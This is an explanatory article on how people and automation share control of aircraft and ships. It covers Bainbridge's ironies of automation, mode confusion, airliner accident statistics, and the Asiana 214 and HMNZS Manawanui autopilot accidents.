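# Human–machine teaming in safety-critical transport: why collaborative autonomy is harder than it sounds

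## How people and machines share control of a vehicle

Human–machine teaming is an arrangement in which a person and an automatic system share one task and each depends on what the other does. In transport the task is moving a vehicle, and such teaming is common. Airline crews fly most of a route on autopilot, a ship can hold its heading for hours with nobody at the wheel, and many new cars steer themselves along a motorway while the driver watches. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard for human factors, defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to carry out. A function is only part of a job, so automating it leaves the person with a different and often stranger job.

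Usually, the machine handles continuous control. An autopilot, for example, repeatedly measures the aircraft's altitude, compares it with the altitude the crew has set, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The person sets the machine's targets, monitors the result, and takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits.

Operators usually choose by selecting a mode, a setting that determines what the system controls and how it responds to their inputs. On early Airbus A320s, a single knob set the descent. When its window showed "33", the aircraft descended at an angle of 3.3 degrees in one mode (only about 800 feet per minute at approach speed) and at 3,300 feet per minute in another. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot acts on a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in.

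How closely people monitor an automated system depends a good deal on how much they trust it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the present conditions. A person may have to take over after a takeover request, which is a signal to resume control, or without warning. By then the person may be out of the loop, having lost track of the situation while the machine handled it. Months or years of monitoring also lead to skill decay, in which people lose the ability to do the task by hand or to reason about it because they lack practice.

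### Levels and types of automation

For cars, the engineering society SAE International sorts these arrangements into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road and stays ready to act at all times |
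| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if it cannot go on | Need not take over |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Rides |

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3, where the duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the car. The levels describe who has which duty, not how well the car drives, so the driver of a Level 2 car must keep watching the road even if the car has steered flawlessly for a thousand miles.

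A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides that work into four classes of function: acquiring information, as when radar detects the car ahead; analysing it, as when software predicts a collision; selecting a decision, such as to brake; and carrying out the action, such as pressing the brakes. A designer can automate each class to a different degree. The paper uses a ten-step scale for decisions. At the lowest step, the computer offers no help. At successively higher steps, it suggests one option, acts if the person approves, or acts unless the person vetoes it in time. At the top, it decides everything and ignores the person.

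Under this scheme, a system that only warns a crew of rising ground is highly automated in its information functions but hardly at all in its actions. Designers should judge each choice first by its effect on the person (workload, situational awareness, complacency, loss of skill), and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. In the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an expert panel had already recommended high automation of decisions only where uncertainty and risk were fairly low. Elsewhere, the panel said, the computer should do no more than suggest a preferred option.

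### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what can go wrong with automation. It is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, but its reasoning applies almost unchanged to vehicles.

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and stepping in when it goes wrong.

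Taking over from automation takes manual skill, which fades without use, especially the judgement of how far to move a control and when. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. Such an operator also cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. A takeover usually happens because something has already failed, so it requires more skill than average.

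Automation also weakens people's ability to diagnose problems. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of monitors who had once controlled them by hand, and that later monitors would lack this experience.

The next difficulty is knowing the current state of the process. An operator in control understands what the process is doing and what it will do next, but that understanding takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. A person who must take over at once acts on minimal information. Drivers have much less time to prepare, since a car at 110 kilometres per hour covers about 300 metres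 in ten seconds.

Watching closely is not enough for the operator to avoid these problems. Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when they fail. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the computer is there because it decides faster and on more variables than a human can, no human can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and a good automatic controller may keep them looking acceptable for some time as it corrects for a developing fault, until it can no longer compensate.

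Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" offers partial remedies. A system should shut itself down where this does little harm, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. In slower failures, operators can use responses they have practised in a simulator, and a period of hands-on control in each shift would maintain their skill. But they cannot practise for faults that nobody has foreseen. The paper's last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

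Bainbridge reasoned from general findings about skill, memory and attention, and gave few measurements from automated plants. A driver in traffic has more to look at than a subject in a vigilance experiment, so we should not assume that the half-hour limit applies unchanged to driving. She also reported evidence that automation can help. In one cockpit simulator study, control was better with an autopilot, and in another, pilots facing an aircraft emergency planned more deeply when the autopilot freed them from flying.

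Thirty years later, though, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which brought together regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, found much of what she had described. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) drew on accidents, incidents, observations of normal flights and interviews. It found that mode confusion errors continued, that pilots sometimes relied too much on automatic systems and were reluctant to intervene, and that manual handling after a transition from automatic control was a weak point. A later review, *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), reached the conclusion stated in its title.

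### What "teaming" adds, and whether the word misleads

The operator Bainbridge describes mainly lacks skill, knowledge and time. Researchers who write about teaming add coordination to that list. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) began with what people need from one another when they work together. The foundation is what they call a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to pursue the shared goal and to give notice before dropping out. They then add three working requirements.

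- **Mutual predictability.** Each party can anticipate what the other will do, and plan around it. Adaptive machines pose a problem here, because a system that keeps adjusting itself to its operator becomes harder for the operator to predict.
- **Directability.** Each party can change what the other is doing as conditions and priorities change.
- **Common ground.** The parties share the knowledge and assumptions that make their signals intelligible, and they repair gaps when they find them. The authors watched an Army exercise in which a brigade commander telephoned a staff officer to make sure he had noticed a change on a display they both could see. The display could not show the commander who had looked at it.

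In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) called for observability and directability. Users must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it fluently.

An autopilot can mask a developing problem, such as ice on a wing. If ice builds up unevenly, one wing produces less lift than the other, and the autopilot corrects for the imbalance without alerting the crew. They may notice nothing wrong until the autopilot nears the limit of its authority, and by the time they take over, the aircraft is already hard to control. A human co-pilot who had to keep turning the wheel further to compensate would probably tell the rest of the crew. Klein and colleagues doubted that a simple alarm would solve the problem, since a fixed threshold tends to trigger it either too early, and so too often, or too late to be useful.

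A serious objection to calling a machine a teammate is that it is a tool, which makes no commitments and bears no responsibility. The label may also encourage people to expect a colleague's help, including a warning before the machine disengages. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues described the aspiration that machines should work "less like tools and more like teammates". The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group instead advised airlines to treat automatic systems as one tool among others, and to stress that pilots are responsible for the flight path at all times.

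Klein and colleagues concede much of the objection. They wrote that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compact that people make with one another, and they compared the best they could imagine to a young child or a novice on the team. But they treat the requirements as challenges for designers, so their argument does not depend on a machine already meeting them. Bainbridge had made the underlying point in 1983 without calling anything a teammate. If people do not know which tasks the computer is handling and how, the same problems arise as in a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility. This can happen with an autopilot because, unlike a hammer, it can change what it is doing while its user looks elsewhere.

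On balance, the word seems useful for designing vehicles but risky for selling them. It misleads most about responsibility. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors is a problematic choice, especially when society still holds the monitor responsible for the outcome. A human colleague can share the blame, but an autopilot can't, so all of it falls on the crew and the people who built and approved the machine.

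### The airliner safety record

The long record of jet airliners suggests that automation has made transport safer, and nothing above shows that it has made transport more dangerous. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations by their technology. The rates below are ten-year averages, and "fatal" accidents include those that cause serious injuries but no deaths.

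| Generation | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Year of that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Early automatic flight systems, dials and gauges | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2, from 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls with flight envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

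IATA, the airlines' trade association, counts more flights and finds a higher rate of fatal accidents, but its rate has also fallen. It went from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to Airways' *IATA 2025 Safety Report*.

Automation surely deserves some credit for the enormous fall from 2.45 to 0.04, but it is unclear how much. The first two generations flew in earlier decades, with different training, air traffic control and regulation, and Airbus credits regulation, safety culture and training with a notable part of the improvement. Only generations 3 and 4 have figures for the same year, and even between those two, the airlines, routes and ages of the aircraft may differ. The comparison also depends on how Airbus assigns and counts crashes. It places the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, so the two MAX crashes of 2018 and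 2019 count toward the older generation's rate. It leaves out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not settled the cause when it published its figures. Generation 4 jets made about 21 million flights in 2025, their busiest year, so a ten-year rate of 0.04 represents fewer than ten fatal accidents, and one more would raise it by at least a tenth. Airbus also has an interest in the comparison, because its aircraft made 79% of generation 4's flights in 2025.

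The figures for particular kinds of accident are more informative because they link a technology to the danger it addresses. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, the rate of fatal accidents in which the crew lost control in flight was 91% lower in generation 4 than in generation 3. Airbus credits envelope protection, which stops the aircraft from exceeding certain limits whatever the pilot commands. The rate of fatal accidents in which crews flew a sound aircraft into the ground fell by 87% from generation 2 to generation 3, as aircraft gained better displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings. Much of this technology informs the pilot or restrains the aircraft near its limits, so the record is weaker evidence for automation that flies the aircraft for hours while a person watches, the kind that worried Bainbridge.

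More years of data will not easily settle the matter. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), cites estimates that when one operation in ten million ends in a fatal accident, the effect of a single safety measure can take up to six years to appear in the statistics. Aviation makes thousands of other changes in that time, which makes the effect of any one of them hard to isolate.

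### What accident reports leave out

Good accident investigators can reconstruct, second by second, what a crew saw, what the automation did and where the two diverged. Their reports are evidence of how shared control can fail that no rate could provide. But they are poor evidence of how often it fails, because a failure that somebody caught seldom leads to a report.

Two fleets can have the same accident rate for different reasons. Suppose crews in one fleet misread a mode on one flight in a thousand and miss the error once in ten thousand times, while crews in another misread a mode on one flight in a hundred thousand but miss the error once in a hundred times. Each fleet has one accident in ten million flights, and their accident files would look alike. But the remedies would be quite different, because the first fleet's machine is more confusing and the second fleet's crews are worse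 at catching their errors.

The same gap distorts arguments about removing the person. Analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and Holbrook and colleagues observe that advocates of more autonomous aircraft have used this figure to justify a smaller role for people. But crews also deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of flights, and most of these flights land normally. In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), the pilots' union ALPA combines the two figures into a ratio. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for each accident. If crews intervened on a fifth of those flights, they made about 126,000 interventions per accident. If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, there were about 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error.

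The ratio is a useful corrective, but it is a bad estimate of lives saved because it counts interventions, and many malfunctions would have hurt nobody if the crew had done nothing. It also does not measure how often pilots made a small problem worse and then recovered.

Better evidence has to come from flights that did not end in accidents. Airlines already place trained observers in cockpits to record errors and recoveries, and experimenters can stage a failure and count how many pilots notice. Accident records cannot replace either method, partly because, as the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found, investigation agencies differ in what they cover, and their methods are poorly suited to tracing how design, training and company policy interact.

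Data from ordinary flights can also change how a detail in an accident report should be interpreted. Holbrook and colleagues describe an analysis that compared the tracks of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports with the published arrival procedures. Only 12.4% of the flights fully followed the procedure's path and altitudes. The reasons are not established, though avoiding bad weather may be one. If a crew deviated from such a procedure before a crash, investigators therefore cannot treat the deviation as the cause without more evidence, because most crews who landed safely also deviated.

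## Asiana 214 (2013): a crew that misread its autothrottle

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and struck the seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people aboard died. The sky was clear and nothing on the aircraft had failed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the pilot flying had turned off automatic speed control without meaning to. The autothrottle, which moves the engines' thrust levers to hold a speed the pilots have chosen, had stopped controlling the speed more than a minute before impact, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit knew.

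### The approach

The pilot flying was a trainee captain with 9,684 flight hours, only 33.5 of them on airline flights in a 777. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a relief first officer watched from the seat behind. The runway's glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down at the correct angle, was out of service. Outside a simulator, the trainee had never flown a 777 approach without a glideslope.

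*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), which follows the NTSB's reconstruction, reports that a controller told the crew to keep to 180 knots (333 km/h) until five nautical miles from the airport, and that the aircraft descended too slowly. At 5.4 nautical miles from the runway, it was 450 feet above the proper path. The trainee flying the aircraft then set the autopilot's target altitude to 3,000 feet. This was routine preparation for a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away, but it put the target above the aircraft. Less than a minute later, at about 1,600 feet according to Plane & Pilot's *Asiana Flight 214*, he selected "flight level change" mode to descend faster.

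| Trainee's action | What the automation did | What he believed |
|---|---|---|
| At about 4,300 feet, selected vertical speed mode and the autothrottle's speed mode | The autopilot held the rate of descent and the autothrottle held the airspeed | The autothrottle was controlling speed (correct) |
| At about 2,250 feet, set a target altitude of 3,000 feet | No mode changed | He apparently forgot the setting within a minute |
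| At about 1,600 feet, selected flight level change | The autopilot raised the nose, and the autothrottle entered thrust mode and added power to climb | The mode would cut thrust and steepen the descent |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | The autothrottle entered HOLD mode and left the levers where he had put them | The autothrottle would resume control of speed |
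| At about 1,300 feet, set a target speed of 137 knots | HOLD continued, so the setting had no effect | The autothrottle would hold 137 knots |

At 500 feet, where Asiana required an approach to be stable, the aircraft was exactly at its target speed of 137 knots and close to the correct path, but it was still slowing and was sinking through the path. The thrust levers were still at idle, with the engines at 24% on the gauge when about 56% was normal. The aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Asiana's rules required a go-around, but the crew continued the approach, as crews do in about 97% of unstable approaches, according to figures in the NTSB report.

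Four lights beside the runway show white to a pilot who is too high and red to one who is too low. At 219 feet all four were red, and the speed was down to about 130 knots. The instructor said "It's low", which could have meant the speed or the height. The trainee apparently took it to mean height and pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. A warning sounded at 120 knots. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward below 100 feet, but the engines needed time to respond. At 39 feet and 103 knots the control column began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to lose lift. The instructor called for a go-around, and about three seconds later the main landing gear and the underside of the tail hit the seawall.

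Cox, the NTSB's operational investigator on the case, reports in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that no one added power until 28 seconds after the speed fell below 137 knots. All three pilots told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to maintain the selected speed, and none could remember where the thrust levers had been.

### How the modes trapped the crew

A pilot can control an aircraft's speed with thrust or by raising and lowering the nose. In vertical speed mode, the 777's autopilot uses the nose to hold a rate of descent, so the autothrottle must control speed. In flight level change mode, the autopilot uses the nose to hold speed, and thrust determines whether the aircraft climbs or descends. When the trainee selected flight level change on the autopilot, this also changed what the autothrottle was doing.

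The effect of selecting flight level change also depended on the target altitude he had set earlier. The mode would have produced a descent if the target had been below the aircraft, but it produced a climb because the target was 3,000 feet, above the aircraft. The old A320 descent knob could mislead a pilot in a similar way because "33" had two meanings.

Whether HOLD was dangerous depended on what the autopilot was doing. The autothrottle had been in HOLD a few minutes earlier, at 6,300 feet, but this was safe because the autopilot was holding 210 knots by adjusting the plane's pitch. After the trainee disconnected the autopilot, no part of the automation was controlling the speed when the autothrottle was in HOLD.

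Pilots and researchers call it an automation surprise when the automation does something the crew did not expect. The unwanted climb was one, and the trainee reacted to it within seconds. His reaction put the autothrottle into HOLD, which did not surprise him because he got the idle thrust and falling speed he wanted. HOLD and speed mode would have looked much the same to him until the aircraft slowed to 137 knots, when speed mode would have added power and HOLD would not. Until then, the only sign of the difference was the word HOLD in green on the flight mode annunciator, a small display of mode names in front of each pilot.

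The 777 also had a safeguard that the trainee was counting on. If the speed stays below a minimum for one second, a disengaged autothrottle normally "wakes up" and restores the speed. With the flaps set for this landing, the minimum was 124 knots, 8 below the reference landing speed of 132. Informa Markets points out the paradox that the wakeup works when the pilots have disconnected the autothrottle but not when it is still connected and in HOLD. The trainee had seen the wakeup in a simulator and told investigators he was "astonished" by it. The demonstration did not include the HOLD exception, so it led him to trust the system to do more than it could.

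Boeing had a sensible reason for HOLD. On older models, Cox explains, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust the thrust briefly. HOLD let them move the levers without disengaging it.

The crew also nearly corrected the autothrottle mode by accident. Each pilot's display has a flight director, which shows how to pitch and bank to follow the selected path. Asiana crews had an informal habit of turning both off for a visual approach and then turning the instructor's side back on. With the autopilot off, having both flight directors off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode. But the slides in the NTSB's *Operational Factors* show that the two switches were never off together. Boeing's manuals did not mention this effect, so the crew had no reason to care about the order.

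Ships can set the same kind of trap, as when the crew of HMNZS Manawanui left an autopilot on in 2024 without realising it.

### Whether pilots notice mode changes

Some of the reasons three pilots missed HOLD were particular to this flight. In *Lasting Impact*, Rosenkrans (2015) reports the account of William Bramble, the NTSB's human performance investigator. The trainee did not call out that he had selected flight level change, and the instructor was busy with the flaps at the time. The trainee was also unusually deferential and the instructor unusually active, which made it less clear who was flying and who was monitoring. Once the speed had fallen too low, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice and the trainee at least 24.

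The trainee had also lost a physical cue that the aircraft was slowing. A pilot flying a 777 by hand normally trims the aircraft so that the control column needs no steady force. The trainee had not done so and was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force at approach speed, so the extra few pounds needed as the aircraft slowed were easy to miss. His previous aircraft was the Airbus A320, which he did not trim by hand.

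But experiments suggest that an ordinary crew could also miss such a change on a normal day. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied pilots' experience with the flight management system, the computer at the centre of cockpit automation, and tested how well pilots understood it and tracked what it was doing. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued for testing experienced practitioners in realistic settings, because simple laboratory tasks can leave out the difficulties that matter. They also warned that "clumsy" technology adds work at the busiest times. On Flight 214, the mode selections, the flap changes and the correction of the descent all fell within the last few miles. A later full-mission simulation on the A320, then one of the most automated airliners, found that mode errors and automation surprises still occurred.

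Knowing how a mode works does little for pilots who don't know the aircraft has entered it. Researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois therefore recorded where pilots looked, in a study described in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000). Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that did not move, with an experimenter as the second pilot. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, scored their flying, and afterwards tested their understanding of the automation. Changes to the runway, altitude and route forced the pilots to reset modes. The researchers also falsified the mode display three times, twice for the autopilot's pitch mode and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilots noticed.

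The team reported in 2007 that pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than they watched the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed changes the automation made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the new mode name but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed these lapses partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding and partly to displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to see.

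Twenty pilots of one aircraft type are a small sample, and an hour packed with awkward events is weak evidence of how often pilots miss mode changes on a routine flight. Eye-tracking is also an imperfect measure of awareness because, as *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out, a pilot can look at an indication without understanding it, or know something without having looked directly at it. Knowing without looking could make pilots seem less aware than they were, but it would not explain failures to respond to a change.

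These results are hard to apply directly to Flight 214 because pilots in the simulator watched airspeed closely, while the Asiana crew missed a falling airspeed as well as a mode change. Bramble's explanation is that pilots' beliefs affect what they check. People check automated readings less as their manual work increases, and this crew thought the autothrottle was controlling their speed. The mode error therefore also made them less likely to check the airspeed, which would have revealed the error. He said practice and training could not easily eliminate this tendency, which is a reason to look for features of the design that mislead pilots.

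### Finding a trap with two state machines

A designer can search for such traps on paper by describing the automation as a state machine, which lists every state the system can be in and where each input leads from that state. The designer then describes the pilot's mental model in the same form and feeds both machines the same inputs. If any sequence of inputs leaves the pilot wrong about something the task depends on, the design and the pilot's understanding of it do not match. For large systems, a program called a model checker does the search, but a simplified autothrottle with three states is small enough to check by hand.

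The autothrottle controls airspeed in SPEED mode, sets power for a climb in THRUST mode, and does not move the thrust levers in HOLD mode. Each entry below gives the state that follows an input, assuming the aircraft is below its target altitude and the autopilot is off when the pilot turns off the flight directors.

| Input | From SPEED | From THRUST | From HOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select flight level change | THRUST | THRUST | THRUST |
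| Pull the levers to idle | SPEED | HOLD | HOLD |
| Turn off both flight directors | SPEED | SPEED | SPEED |

The pilot's mental model has only SPEED and THRUST. It matches the table except that the pilot thinks pulling the levers to idle in THRUST returns the autothrottle to SPEED. We write each situation as a pair, with the real state first and the pilot's belief second, and start from (SPEED, SPEED).

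1. From (SPEED, SPEED), selecting flight level change leads to (THRUST, THRUST). The other two inputs change nothing.
2. From (THRUST, THRUST), turning off the flight directors leads back to (SPEED, SPEED). Pulling the levers to idle leads to (HOLD, SPEED).
3. From (HOLD, SPEED), selecting flight level change leads to (THRUST, THRUST), and turning off the flight directors leads to (SPEED, SPEED). Pulling the levers to idle again changes nothing.

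No new pairs appear, so the search is complete. Three of the six possible pairs are reachable, and in one of them the pilot believes the autothrottle is controlling the speed when it is not. The two inputs the trainee made are enough to reach that pair. The pilot in the example makes this mistake even though he knows that flight level change can add power, which the trainee did not expect.

One fix is to make the autothrottle return to SPEED when the pilot lets go of the levers. The two models would then match everywhere. But a pilot who wants to keep the engines at idle for a while would have to disconnect the autothrottle first, which is the inconvenience HOLD was meant to remove.

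The other repair is to teach the pilot about HOLD. This also makes the models match, but only for a pilot who notices every input. Suppose a fully trained instructor does not see the trainee select flight level change. The machine moves from SPEED to THRUST, but the instructor believes it is still in SPEED. When the trainee then pulls the levers to idle, the machine enters HOLD. The instructor still believes it is in SPEED, because he knows that pulling the levers has no lasting effect in that mode.

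The hard part of using this method on a real aircraft is finding out what pilots believe. The designer has to work this out from interviews, tests and training material, and different pilots believe different things. The search also shows only that a mismatch is possible, not how often one will occur or whether the crew will notice the falling speed and recover.

### Crew, training or design

Both companies put primary responsibility on the pilots but disagreed about whether anything else was at fault. Boeing told the NTSB that the aircraft's systems had worked as expected and "did not contribute to the accident" (Claims Journal, 2014). Boeing pointed to the many visible and physical signs that speed and thrust were too low, and said that a go-around would have prevented the crash.

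Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed. But it also blamed both the logic that disabled the minimum-speed protection, and a low-speed warning that came too late for a recovery so close to the ground. According to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777’s Autothrottle Design* (2014), the airline wanted regulators to require an earlier, audible alert. It also argued that the autothrottle should have kept the proper speed even after HOLD. KQED reported that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the crash.

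The NTSB's probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated the speed control, monitored the airspeed poorly and went around too late. The contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The board also listed the crew's poor communication, the trainee's lack of training in visual approaches, the instructor's weak supervision, and fatigue. It was unusual for the board to fault the system's complexity, according to the Associated Press report in Wings Magazine, *Pilot mismanagement cause of Flight 214 crash* (2014).

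Boeing's best evidence was the 777's record of 18 years in service without a fatal accident before this one. An autothrottle design that could mislead pilots, but had caused no earlier fatal accident and could be overridden by any crew pushing two levers forward, does not look like a gross defect.

There were signs that crews had met this trap before and recovered. One Asiana ground instructor had met it on several approaches and warned his students about it, including the accident trainee. Nobody put his warning in the airline's manuals or asked Boeing about it. Many of the other 777 pilots investigators interviewed did not know the autothrottle could go dormant. In 2000, Mumaw, a Boeing researcher, had listed poor understanding of the vertical path, energy management and "where the 'traps' lie" among the known gaps in pilots' knowledge. Boeing was then planning guidance for the older 757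 and 767 on how individual modes could trap a pilot, and Mumaw gave flight level change as an example of a mode.

Boeing was right that the autothrottle worked as designed, but the design could still have contributed to the crash. Without the exception for HOLD, the autothrottle would have begun adding power soon after the speed fell below 124 knots, roughly five seconds before the instructor did, based on the reported speeds and heights. That might well have been enough for the aircraft to clear the seawall, which it struck with its landing gear and tail. The crew's failure still matters more, because they had 28 seconds, a clear view and several instruments that showed the danger, whatever mode the autothrottle was in.

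Before the NTSB finished its investigation, Asiana announced more simulator time on landings without automatic guidance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots switched off system that might have averted crash* (2014). It later added straight-in visual approaches to its syllabus. The NTSB also asked the airline to let pilots fly by hand more often. Asiana's policy had been to use as much automation as possible, and its crews usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The loss of Air France 447 in 2009, whose crew had to fly by hand after the autopilot disconnected, had already raised the question of how much hand-flying practice pilots need.

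The NTSB can recommend design changes but has no power to order them. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to require Boeing to improve 777 training, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. It also asked for a special review of how the 777's automation controls airspeed, to help manufacturers make present and future systems more intuitive, and for requirements for a low-energy alert suited to the phase of flight. The 777's existing alert was meant to prevent a stall in cruise, where a crew has thousands of feet to recover. Near the ground, an alert has to account for height and for the seconds that idling engines need to respond.

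## HMNZS Manawanui (2024): an autopilot left on without the crew realising

On the evening of 5 October 2024, HMNZS Manawanui, a survey ship of the Royal New Zealand Navy, ran onto a reef off the Samoan island of Upolu because its autopilot was holding a course towards land and nobody on the bridge realised it was on. Unlike the Asiana crew, who found out very late that anything was wrong, the ship's officers knew about a minute after their first attempt to turn that the ship was not responding, but they misread the reason. All 75 people aboard survived. The ship caught fire, capsized and sank the next day.

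The fullest account is the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*. The court heard 64 witnesses and studied the ship's voyage data recorder, which stored bridge audio and thruster movements. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities and had no power to find anyone guilty.

### Five minutes from autopilot to reef

Two azimuth thrusters drove and steered Manawanui. These are propellers under the stern that swivel to push in any direction. When the ship was "in hand", an officer on the bridge set the angle and power of each thruster. In autopilot, the system held a chosen heading by adjusting the starboard thruster while the port one pointed straight along the ship. The Court used this difference to work out when the autopilot was on.

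The ship was mapping uncharted water before a meeting of Commonwealth leaders in Samoa. At 18:11:13 it turned to a heading of 340°, roughly north-north-west, which pointed it at the reef. The officer of the watch, who had charge of the ship, meant to turn right again, towards the east, before reaching it.

| Time | What the officers did | What the ship did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | Put the ship in autopilot, by the Court's assessment | Held 340° at about 6 knots |
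| 18:14:47 | Set both thrusters to turn right | Held 340° |
| 18:15:29 | Asked for a sharper angle and raised power from 40% to about 50% | Held 340° |
| 18:15:53 | Set the angle to 90° and power to about 75% | Held 340° |
| 18:16:43 | Ordered both thrusters astern at 80% power | Kept thrusting ahead |
| 18:17:00 | Raised power to 100% | Kept thrusting ahead and gained speed |
| 18:17:59 | The captain, 39 seconds after reaching the bridge, said to turn instead of going astern | Struck the reef at about 10.7 knots |
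| 18:18:23 | Reported that the engines were shut down | Lost thrust |
| 18:27:40 | Disengaged the autopilot | Answered the thruster controls again |

The officer's controls no longer steered the ship but apparently still changed its power, so each attempt to turn harder or to brake drove it faster along the old heading. At 18:15 Manawanui was about half a nautical mile from the reef, a distance that takes five minutes to cover at 6 knots. It hit the reef three minutes later, so the added power left roughly two minutes less for somebody to find the mistake. The added power also made the impact worse, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, and at 10.7 knots the ship had about three times as much as at 6.

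### Why the officers blamed the thrusters

Forgetting the autopilot was an ordinary slip. According to the recorder data, the ship changed steering mode four times in nine minutes, going into hand at 18:04, autopilot by 18:06, hand by 18:11 and autopilot again at 18:13, during a survey that had begun the night before. Turns did not always require a change of mode, since the ship had altered course in autopilot at 17:46. The officer of the watch told the Court that a question from his supervisor had distracted him. He may have meant their recorded conversation about machinery breakdown drills, which took place 28 seconds after the autopilot went on.

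If a ship does not turn when an officer believes it is under manual control, either the autopilot is still on or the thrusters have failed. The first missed turn was consistent with both explanations. At 18:15:57 the officer of the watch reported "no steering to starboard", and from then on the bridge team treated the problem as a mechanical failure.

The officers had reasons to find a failure plausible. A defect in one of the ship's azimuth thrusters had delayed sailing by a day, and they had just been talking about breakdowns. The Court does not claim that either fact shaped their judgement.

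Other signs pointed to the autopilot. Both thrusters had stopped following steering orders at the same moment, which would require either two simultaneous failures or a shared fault. The ship also kept its heading in a 20 to 25 knot wind on its starboard quarter, when a ship with no working steering would probably have wandered. But these signs are much easier to see in a written timeline than on a bridge three minutes from a reef, and the officers' own orders were changing the ship's speed, which must have made its behaviour harder to interpret.

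The crew also did not need to work out which explanation was right. The navy's emergency card for a failed thruster began with switching from autopilot to hand control. If that did not help, the crew was to take all thrust off the affected thruster. Because switching to hand control came first, following the card would have disengaged an autopilot left on by mistake even if the crew had diagnosed something else. The second step would at least have stopped the ship from accelerating. Nobody carried out either step before the grounding. Drills in dealing with engineering failures had been scheduled for late that morning but were dropped because the ship was so close to the reef.

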